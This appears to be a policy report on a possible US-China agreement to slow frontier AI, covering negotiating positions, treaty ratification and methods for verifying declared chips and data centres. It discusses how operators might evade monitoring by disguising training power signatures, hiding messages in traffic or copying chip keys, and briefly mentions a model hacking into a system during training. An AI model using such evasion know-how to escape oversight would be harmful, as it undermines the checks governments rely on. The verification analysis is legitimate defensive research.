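| Both countries stop immediately | The gap in capability stays as it is |
| Both continue at half speed | China needs 14 months to reach today's American level |
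| Both stop at the same higher level of capability | The United States stops first and China draws level |

China has reason to object to an immediate stop, and the United States to a shared ceiling. In September 2026 China Daily called American proposals for a slowdown "self-serving", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who said that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China. Both criticisms appeared in Chinese state media, but the suspicion has some basis, because Amodei had called for slower development together with tighter restrictions on Chinese developers, so that the United States would keep its lead.

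Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia oppose any stability that preserves the status quo. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, however, Japan accepted about three tons of battleships for every five that Britain or the United States could have. It came to resent the ratio and in 1934 gave notice that it would leave the treaty. A country that is behind may therefore accept an agreement that preserves the gap for years, but it will have a reason to leave once it thinks it can catch up.

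A lead can make the country in front more cautious and the one behind more reckless. Suppose a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equal countries would then be in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause if the other does, so they could agree to pause. If one was far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both chose the same policy, it would pause whatever its rival did. Its rival would race even if it was sure the leader would pause, because racing would raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. It would join the pause only if it thought a catastrophe was at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win was good.

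The leader may therefore have to give up some of its advantage. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh describe a stable arrangement in which the leader stops at a chosen point and waits for either safety research or its rival to catch up. The follower continues at full speed until the two are level. Stopping makes sense for the leader only if the danger of moving further ahead outweighs the profits.

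Making second place more attractive could help too. In the first payoff table, if second place were worth 8 instead of 2, a country would gain only 1.6 by speeding up alone, which is less than what it would lose from the danger. To make second place more attractive, the United States and China could each promise to share the medical and economic benefits of AGI if they built it first. But the winner might break that promise, and the loser could do little about it. China might find a delivery of advanced chips more convincing, although the chips would also help it catch up.

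## What do the governments in Washington, Beijing and London want?

In Washington, the president, Congress and the heads of the AI companies disagree about slowing AI development, so the United States doesn't fit game theorists' usual assumption that a government is a single player that knows what it wants. Trump was more open to safeguards in November 2026 than he had been in September. China's leaders agree in public, but foreign analysts dispute which dangers they really fear. Britain has promised to make AI cooperation a priority, although it builds few of the models that an agreement would cover.

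### Trump's case against a slowdown

Trump's main argument is that the United States is winning and that restraint would help China catch up. In May 2026 he called off the signing of an order on vetting powerful AI models hours before the ceremony because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Trump pulls back AI vetting order* (2026). In June he signed a slightly slimmer version, which created a voluntary programme for the government to test powerful new models thirty days before their release, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

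Trump became more emphatic after Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 26 September, just after Xi's visit to Washington, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also said he would rather not "integrate" with China on AI, because a country in the lead should not open its work to its rival (ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)).

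Trump does accept that the government should punish misconduct. On the morning of the September summit, he wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). He later told CBS that officials had phoned the leader of a big AI company, who was reportedly doing something bad with AI, and said to get ready to go to jail. Such threats might stop a reckless executive, but they do little to affect the pace of development, because building a more capable model is not a crime.

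In November Trump sounded more flexible. "I don't mind guardrails," he said in the CBS interview broadcast on 8 November, as long as they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He was also open to working with Democrats on safeguards, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. But on 19 November he told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). The next day he promised joint guardrails with Xi.

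China's foreign ministry also recorded Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence" in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These statements are consistent if he objects to rules made by international bodies but would consider a bargain between two presidents. If so, a text that he and Xi signed would have a better chance than one from the United Nations, whatever its terms.

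Trump also said in the CBS interview that the risk was not nearly as real as people claim, and that competing with China made it worth taking, according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026). For a government with those beliefs, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Chinese promises would not change that, though a serious accident might.

### How large is the American lead?

Trump told CBS that China was a year behind the United States in AI. Most other estimates of the gap are shorter. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* collects several from American officials, and *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) gives the usual view of Western experts.

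| Who estimated it | How far China was behind |
|---|---|
| Trump, November 2026 | One year |
| US Commerce Department, 2026, for the model DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months |
| Western experts in Volz and Metz, September 2026 | Around six months |
| David Sacks, then White House AI adviser, 2025 | Three to six months |

These figures do not all measure the same thing, since the Commerce Department looked at one model and Sacks was speaking a year earlier. Some people in the industry now say the two countries are about even, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified to Congress that Chinese models were several months or more behind and that a shortage of computing power was holding their developers back.

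If Trump is right that the United States is a year ahead, it could spend six months on safety and still be in front. He concludes instead that a country with a large lead has no reason to negotiate. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked on 29 September, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). That makes sense only if the lead will last, because a government that expects its rival to catch up should want to settle terms while it still has something to trade, such as access to chips.

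### The White House Accord

Trump prefers companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September he and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), each company is to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry
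- have an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- hire an independent outside auditor to assess them
- appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The companies must also keep their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That would cover incidents during training, such as the intrusion into the Australian Medicare service.

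Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. It does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they should apply, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no single method of testing. Two companies could therefore pass their audits after very different checks. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called Trump unserious about the risks.

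The companies promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If these standards are specific, American negotiators could offer them to China as a model for both countries' developers. The Accord also allows its terms to be made law later. But it has no provision for slowing development, and a company that finished its audits quickly could develop AI as fast as before.

### Who disagrees with Trump?

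Several of the executives Trump relies on to regulate themselves want the government to do more. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. But Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, thinks people exaggerate the risks.

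Sacks, who still advises Trump, suspects the companies' motives. He said that Amodei's plan looked like "regulatory capture", in which established companies obtain rules that keep out newer ones. He also said that the companies feared lawsuits if their products enabled a cyberattack, and that any company frightened by its own models could slow down without permission. It could, but a company that stopped alone would soon fall behind the others. In The Standard's *AI looms large ahead of Xi, Trump summit* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies calls this "a prisoner's dilemma at two levels", because companies and countries both fear that their rivals would carry on if they slowed down.

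Within the administration, Bessent favours modest, voluntary guardrails. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, opposes a moratorium because he expects China would then overtake the United States, though he told reporters that some safety measures were necessary (Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026)). Kat Cammack, a Republican congresswoman, argued that Beijing would be happy to watch Americans frighten themselves into slowing down.

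Republicans lost their majorities in both houses of Congress in the November midterms. The result will give Democrats new powers over budgets, hearings and subpoenas, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). From January they will be able to call company heads to testify under oath and demand documents about incidents. They will need two-thirds of both houses to pass a law that Trump opposes, and they cannot make him negotiate with Xi.

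### Why an American signature may not last

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, or 67 if all 100 vote. Republicans held 53 seats before the midterms and lost at least seven, according to CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview*. Even if every Democrat supported an AI treaty, it could need as many as 13 Republican votes. New START got 13 Republican votes in 2010, when the Senate approved it 71 to 26. In 1999 a treaty banning all nuclear tests got only 48 votes and was rejected.

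A president can avoid this Senate vote by signing an executive agreement instead of a treaty, but the next president can leave it just as easily. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016. Trump took the United States out in 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026. An AI agreement that Trump signed next year might bind the United States only until his term ends in January 2029.

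Both houses of Congress can also approve an agreement by ordinary majorities, as they did in 1972 for an interim agreement that limited American and Soviet missile launchers. Such an agreement would be harder to abandon than one with only a president's signature and would need fewer Republican votes than a treaty, though opponents in the Senate can usually delay a bill unless 60 senators vote to end debate. A president can abandon even a ratified treaty, as George W. Bush did in 2002 when he left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking the Senate.

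China's legislature approves what the party leadership has decided, so Xi could commit China to an agreement quickly. He or a successor could also withdraw quickly, with no opposition party to object.

### Xi's formula

At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that China and the United States had a responsibility to ensure that AI was "always under human control". He repeated the phrase in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Global Times (2026). At a conference in Shanghai in July, he had called for shared rules and technical standards.

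The formula does not specify which humans should have control, what they should do to keep it, or how fast development may go. Both countries could endorse it and continue developing AI at full speed. Xi also said he wants competition with the United States to be like a race in which each side catches up with the other, not a wrestling match with a winner and a loser. China would benefit from such a race because it is behind.

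Chinese officials have been much less receptive to a slowdown. Asked about it on 21 September, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, and called for open and inclusive development. His remarks appear in *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), which the Russian state outlet Sputnik copied from Chinese state media. Guo was criticising the American debate. He did not say that China would refuse every limit, but he offered no terms on which it would accept one.

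The Chinese government regulates algorithms and training data and requires companies to label AI-generated content, so Trump's claim that China "has no guardrails" is wrong. In Global Times' *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University adds that China has special rules for AI that imitates people and for AI agents. She thinks China and the United States could compete without one having to lose. China has more AI regulation than the United States, but its rules cover how companies build and sell their products. None of them caps how capable a model may be, and China has not agreed to develop AI more slowly.

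### Whom would a slowdown favour?

Chinese officials have "a deeply ingrained suspicion" that talks about restraint are a trap to slow China down, according to Jonathan Czin of the Brookings Institution. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Global Times that no company would really slow down, because each wanted the others to do so while it kept going. The newspaper also cited Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. With the gap that small, a freeze would look to many Chinese readers like an attempt to stop China just before it caught up.

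Trump made the opposite accusation in September, when he wrote that China was the only country happy about the campaign against AI. He is objecting to a slowdown by the United States alone, which would hurt his own country, whereas Beijing objects to a joint stop that would freeze the American lead.

Other disputes add to the mistrust. In September the US government accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, or training a model on the output of a more capable one. China's embassy had earlier called similar charges baseless. American restrictions on selling chips to China make it easier for Beijing to believe that safety is a pretext. China's security services also see AI as a contest, and in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called it "the main battleground" of global competition.

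### What do China's leaders fear?

Chan thinks China's leaders do not see AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* quotes his view that they worry more that people could use AI to start a mass movement strong enough to topple the Communist Party. American companies already use AI to build better AI and fear losing control of the process. Chinese companies, which have less computing power, see that point as a long way off.

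Some evidence suggests that Beijing worries about losing control of AI. *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) notes that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had explicitly called for measures to prevent a loss of human control. A major party decision in 2024 linked AI safety to national security, and Xi helped to edit a study guide that repeated the point. In September 2026 an American official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's remarks reflected growing concern within China about whether either government could contain the technology.

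Speeches and study guides are easy to produce, however, and they are compatible with Chan's view that Beijing sees the danger as distant. China's leaders probably take losing control of AI seriously as a future problem but don't think it urgent enough to stop trying to catch up. Their fear of unrest could still help negotiators, because the Communist Party wants to control what citizens read and so has its own reasons to dislike AI that nobody controls.

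Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. Leading researchers from China and the West, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed joint statements on catastrophic risk. Singer describes three of their proposals: emergency agreements between national safety authorities, a framework for stopping work on models that reach certain levels of risk, and international funding for research on verification. The framework would amount to a conditional pause. The signatories included Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, but they had no authority to commit Beijing.

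In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive who has worked in the United States and China, says the common belief that China wouldn't slow AI development if the United States did is one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries. His view is untested, because the United States has never offered to slow down if China does the same.

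### A Chinese-led AI organisation

China also wants to write some of the rules itself. In July 2025 Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and said that AI should not become the exclusive game of a few countries and companies. A year later, Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) described China as still "building a rival governance body".

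The organisation could appeal to developing countries that want access to AI and have little say in Washington or Brussels. It is a less promising place to negotiate a slowdown. Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes American membership very unlikely, and without the United States its members could not limit the developers with the most capable models. Its standards might still influence testing and labelling, particularly in countries that use Chinese models.

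### What Britain can offer

Burnham told the United Nations in September that AI cooperation would be "at the heart of the UK's G20 Presidency next year", with the summit in Manchester, according to LBC. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, so Britain would avoid the argument it had before Bletchley about whether to invite non-democratic states. But the group works by consensus, so a president who opposes global rules could remove any sentence he disliked, and its declarations are not binding. Britain might get more from arranging talks between American and Chinese officials in the months before the summit.

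Britain's best asset is probably the AI Security Institute. It opened in 2023 as the first government body of its kind, and other countries copied it. Its staff know how to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon or deceive its developer. They could help American and Chinese officials agree on what a test should measure without either country handing over a model. Singer thought that Britain could act as a bridge on a few such dangers, because neither government wants terrorists to get help making biological weapons. He also warned that technical exchanges could improve China's own AI, so Britain would have to choose carefully what to share.

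Britain looks less like a neutral host now than it did when Singer was writing in 2024. In 2025 it sided with the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration. On 15 November 2026 it joined the United States and eight other countries, not including China, in a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Beijing could reasonably ask whether a country in that group would judge Chinese and American models by the same standard.

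Britain also depends on American companies. Its institute can test frontier models largely because developers choose to provide them, and British businesses and public services use American AI and data centres. A British minister who pressed hard for a slowdown would risk losing the institute's access to models or starting a trade dispute with Washington. Britain can still propose terms, but this dependence limits what it can threaten if others refuse.

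### Could middle powers act together?

Countries in Britain's position would have more influence as a group. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued at Davos in January 2026 that middle powers should act together so that larger powers could not dictate terms to each of them separately. On AI, he wanted like-minded democracies to cooperate so that they would not have to choose between the great powers and the biggest technology companies.

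Amodei wants democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and to negotiate with authoritarian powers. Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the European Union could start by agreeing on common tests and a common form for reporting incidents, then requiring any company that sells frontier models in their markets to use both. American and Chinese developers would have to meet these rules or lose customers, even if their governments did not sign an agreement.

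A slowdown would be much harder for them to arrange. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make equipment and parts that every frontier developer needs, but most of them rely on American military protection and earn a great deal from the AI boom. The November declaration shows that Western governments can agree on technology with non-democratic states, since two of its ten signatories, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, are Gulf monarchies. But that agreement was about securing supplies for AI, and the Emirates want more data centres.

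### Which obstacles could a change of policy remove?

The table starts with the obstacle that governments could remove most easily.

| Obstacle | What could remove it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's refusal to negotiate limits | A decision by Trump or his successor | Beijing would still have to agree |
| Voluntary American rules without penalties | An act of Congress | Trump could veto it until 2029 |
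| China's fear of a frozen American lead | Terms that let China catch up, or access to more chips | The United States would have to give up an advantage |
| Different views of how dangerous AI is | Shared tests and prompt reports of incidents | Each side could read the same evidence differently |
| Doubt that the United States will keep its word | Approval by the Senate or by both houses | A later president could still withdraw |

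Trump's opposition is the first obstacle to address because he has already changed his tone once, within two months and without any concession from China. China's fear is harder to deal with because any terms generous enough to calm it would offer Trump's critics in Congress a reason to say he had given China the lead.

American reliability comes last because no administration can promise how the next one will behave. Chinese negotiators might therefore prefer an agreement that benefits both sides throughout, such as one to exchange test results regularly, to one in which China stops now in return for something after 2029.

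## How could declared chips and data centres be checked?

At a declared site, inspectors would need to confirm that the chips on the state's list are there and did only the work the operator reported. Baker and colleagues split the problem into four questions: whether the chips did the reported work, whether that work followed the rules, whether the chips did anything else, and whether the state has other data centres that it never reported. A state that wanted to cheat would look for the question that inspectors were worst at answering, so inspectors would need good answers to all four.

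The six ways of checking that Baker and colleagues describe, which they call layers, could each help with all four questions.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | Depends on the chip's maker and owner | Partly on sale, but probably not secure against a state |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data that chips exchange | The best versions need redesigned hardware | Designs only |
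| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare electricity use with the reported work | Imprecise | Laboratory tests and simulations |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | A few loyal people may keep a secret | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings | In use already |

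In 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that the three human layers would need little preparation, but that a determined state could probably evade the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. The human layers matter most for finding secret projects. Most routine checking at a declared site would rely on the technical layers, and several research teams designed or tested parts of these in 2026.

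### Registering and counting the chips

At a declared site with 10,000 H100 chips in servers of eight, the owner would first give inspectors the serial number and position of every chip, and the inspectors would check this list against sales records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, so governments could fill in much of a register from existing records. The other 4.5 million would take more work. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of them to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners.

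Next, the inspectors would visit and could compare the building with its plans to rule out hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants, and then count the chips. On later visits, they might check only a random sample of 300 serial numbers. If 100 of the 10,000 chips were missing, they would have a 95% chance of noticing. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves clusters of up to 16 chips unregulated. If only 16 chips were missing, the chance would be 39%. Monthly visits with a new random sample each time would raise it to 91% after five months, provided that nobody put the chips back before each visit.

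Between visits, cameras would show whether anyone was carrying chips out. The footage could stay in the building, where inspectors would view it, and the camera housings would show signs of any tampering. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that owners send broken devices to a trusted facility for destruction. Under the draft treaty, officials would have to certify that destruction.

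Inspectors could also check a chip's location from a distance. A server at a known place would send the chip a request, and the chip would sign its answer with a secret key. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres of the server. This would show roughly where the chip was without foreign inspectors entering the building. But if someone copied the key, another device could answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem.

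### Security features inside the chips

Counting chips shows how much computing a site could do, but not what it is doing. The most direct way to find out is to have the chips record what they run. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only if its basic software carries an approved digital signature. That software could log what the chip runs and sign the log, so that inspectors would notice if anyone changed it afterwards.

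A second feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties who distrust each other run a program on data that they want to keep secret. A Chinese developer could load its encrypted model, American inspectors could load an encrypted safety test, and the chip would release only a pass or a fail. Both sides would read the program beforehand to check that it did nothing else. A single pass or fail contains too little information to reveal a large model's weights, which can fill terabytes. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this technology with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

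No other technical layer would reveal as much about what the chips are doing. But chipmakers designed these features for ordinary customers, and their security record is mixed. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break the security of an Intel component with a high security certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own security technologies and those of its rival AMD.

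A treaty would also expose the chips to attack by the operator of a declared site, which has them in its own building and could have a government's resources. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), chipmakers do not plan for physical attacks, and new hardware security features take years to develop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that using AI chips to certify their own work for governments still requires research.

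Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in a chip's circuits after manufacture, so a mistake could mean replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. This is a good reason to start with equipment that inspectors can attach to chips already in use.

### Measuring electricity use

A chip draws current in a different pattern when it trains a model than when it answers users' questions or sits idle. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether an outside sensor clamped onto the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip could detect the difference. The detector learned only the current pattern of permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. On the test day, it caught all 188 short episodes of training that interrupted the permitted work, typically within three seconds,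 and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Even at that rate, a site with ten thousand chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when many chips triggered alarms at the same time, since a large training run needs many chips at once. But Kimpson used one chip and a very small model, and did not test whether an operator could evade the detector by changing its methods.

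The detector also needs an honest recording of permitted work for comparison. If the operator secretly trained a model during that recording, the detector could learn to treat training as normal and later miss it. Inspectors could test the detector by running some training themselves, but Kimpson found that this would not expose every such failure. Inspectors could instead make the recording on their own chips, if the patterns were similar enough across chips.

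Kimpson summarises two other tests from 2026, in which detectors learned from labelled examples of training and permitted work. Gargiulo and Kulp identified training with 97% accuracy from the current a chip drew, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% with readings from inside nine types of chip. Some disguises that were not in the examples were much harder to catch, and one reduced Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate to 43%. Another disadvantage of readings from inside the chip is that the operator controls the chip.

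A single power meter for a whole site would be cheaper and less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one designed to detect the regular rhythm of a large training run. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs. The best disguise concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required two to nearly four times as much compute to get the same result. These results come from simulated power data, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) treats how tightly such sensors can limit hidden work as an open question.

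### Making the hours add up

Meters can also help inspectors check whether an operator has left anything out of its report. Over 30 days, the 10,000 chips provide 300,000 chip-days of work. Suppose the operator reports a single training run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, each chip does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the run would take about 231,000 chip-days. The operator would have to explain the other 69,000 chip-days, perhaps by showing that the chips were idle or serving customers.

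The number of chip-days a run takes depends on how efficiently the operator uses its chips. If its engineers reached 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, the run took only 185,000 chip-days. The inspectors would then overestimate the run's use by 46,000 chip-days, enough for a secret run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is twice the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

Inspectors could assume that every operator was highly efficient, but then an honest operator with less skilled engineers could not account for all its chip hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators become more efficient, which would save them money, though the US government might object to teaching Chinese companies to get more out of their chips. The method works best when the treaty's limit is far above the margin of error, and the limit will probably have to fall as algorithms improve.

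### Watching and limiting the connections

Chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly, so inspectors could also monitor the connections. Tapping the links between individual chips would be very difficult, because they carry around a terabyte a second and often use proprietary designs. Links between servers are slower and easier to reach, but a tap on one could still fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to record only random samples. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from such samples that a cluster ran only the program its operator declared.

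*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping only the connections between a site and the outside world. A device would calculate hashes of everything that passed through. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. Inspectors would receive the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Later the inspectors would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility and show that it came from declared work. If one record in a thousand was false, 3,200 such checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the site handled.

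The operator could watch the line carrying the hashes to the inspectors and confirm that nothing else was leaving. The device would also standardise the timing and labelling of the traffic, in which an operator might hide messages. The device would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the site, though it would not stop the training itself. Cankaya and colleagues have only designed the device so far. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

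Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. If a group serving chatbot users produced 100,000 words or parts of words a second, each sent with about 200 bytes of packaging, it would need to send about 20 megabytes a second. Training a model with 70 billion internal numbers across several groups in the usual way would require each group to share about 140 gigabytes of corrections at every step. At 20 megabytes a second, this would take nearly two hours, while a normal training step takes seconds.

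Inspectors could enforce this restriction without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart think it would need only minor changes to existing technology. But a group of chips could still train a model by itself. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, 128 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, and 10²⁵ in just over six years. Groups of this size would therefore suit a limit of 10²⁵ much better than the limit in the draft treaty. Training methods that exchange less data would also weaken the restriction.

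### Repeating a sample of the work

Inspectors could check a report by repeating part of the work it describes. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors could choose two consecutive copies at random, resume training from the first with the reported code and data, and see whether the result matches the second. For a model in use, they could rerun a sample of the recorded questions and compare the answers with the recorded ones. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the records would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model.

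Even an honest report might not exactly match the result when a training run is repeated. Computers round numbers, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order can depend on how busy a server is. Over a long run, these differences can build up until the repeat produces a noticeably different model, according to *Hawkeye* (2026). If inspectors accept small differences, an operator may be able to hide something within them.

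Researchers have made progress on this problem for models in use. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes predicting a model's exact outputs across four types of Nvidia chip, which would let inspectors treat any difference as a failure. Training is harder to check, partly because an operator might invent a record that looks consistent. Inspectors could require the operator to train on data in a random order it did not choose, and test whether each saved copy of the model has memorised the data it was supposedly trained on last. As of 2025, researchers had tested these defences only in limited experiments.

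The repeated work would need a place where neither side could cheat. Baker and colleagues describe a small computing centre in which the inspectors supply and guard the machines, while the operator's side controls the building and checks everything that leaves. This would assure the inspectors that nobody had altered their machines and the operator that its model had not left the room. Scher and Thiergart call computers that both sides trust "a tall order".

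Inspectors could use the same centre for safety tests. An AI auditor might examine the code there and report only whether the developer had complied. Its memory could then be wiped, unlike a human inspector's. But both governments would first have to agree on which AI to use.

### Chips that report and chips that enforce

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing much of this monitoring inside a sealed case around each AI chip. A small second processor in the case would monitor all data entering or leaving the chip. If anyone tried to open the case, the processor would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip. Processors from many chips could combine their records to confirm, for example, that a model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure.

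Governments would have to decide whether the processor should only report what the chip does or also be able to stop it. Aarne and Petrie distinguish a fixed ruleset, which restricts every user in the same way, from discretionary control, which lets someone choose which chips to restrict.

| Type of control | If an owner begins a forbidden training run | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting only | The chip keeps working, but the owner can no longer prove that it is complying | Other states may respond too late |
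| Fixed ruleset | The chip refuses to continue | A bad rule or software fault affects every user |
| Discretionary control | An authorised party can shut the chip down | That party can also shut it down for other reasons |

Chips that only report their use would give warning of a breakout but could not prevent it. A state could stop providing records and start a forbidden run, and its rivals would know quickly but would still have to decide what to do. A ruleset enforced by the chips would prevent this unless the state could break into the cases. It would also work against an owner who did not fear punishment.

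But someone has to write and change the rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each processor could require a software update about every three months and block the chip if none arrived. Whoever approved the updates would then have power over every chip in the system. Aarne and Petrie would require several states to agree, with basic rules to fall back on if they didn't. China would still be unlikely to accept a ruleset if the United States could block an update and the fallback rules didn't let Chinese hospitals and businesses keep using their chips. Reporting chips would probably be easier to agree on first, although compliance would then depend more on deterrence.

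### Who has to trust the hardware?

Each method requires both sides to trust different things.

| Method | What inspectors must trust | What the operator must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the chip | Nobody has altered the chip or built in a weakness | The features don't leak secrets or allow sabotage |
| Power meters | All the electricity passes through the meter | The meter records and sends only what both sides agreed |
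| Taps on outside connections | The site has no hidden connections | Nobody can recover its data from the hashes |
| Repeated work | The samples are random and the records are genuine | Nothing but the result leaves the room |

Trust in the chips will be hardest to establish, because companies in one rival country design many of the chips the other would have to rely on. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. American inspectors would have similar worries about Huawei's chips. Such suspicions have a precedent. Aarne and Petrie recall that people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two encryption standards.

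The two countries could design the monitoring hardware together and require a reason for every design choice. If they couldn't cooperate that closely, each could supply its own processor for every case, and the AI chip would work only when the two processors agreed. An American processor would then guard against a flaw in the Chinese one, and vice versa. Aarne and Petrie's illustrative cost for two processors is 10% of the AI chip's price, compared with 5% for one. Each country could also supply its own case, with one fitted inside the other.

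Both countries would also have to watch the factories. If inspectors took apart one in every thousand finished devices, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one altered device if there were 1,000 of them, and a 99% chance if there were 5,000. Distributing devices to customers at random would make it harder for anyone cheating to obtain the altered ones. But a single altered device might be enough to steal a model, so sampling protects better against large secret training runs than against theft.

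### Abuse by inspectors

Inspectors could use their access to steal trade secrets or prepare an attack. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could put too much information and power in too few hands. To guard against these risks, the operator could inspect a random sample of the monitoring devices, accompany every inspector and limit how much data leaves the site. Using any power to shut chips down could require several countries' approval. A register of data centres would also give a rival a list of military targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

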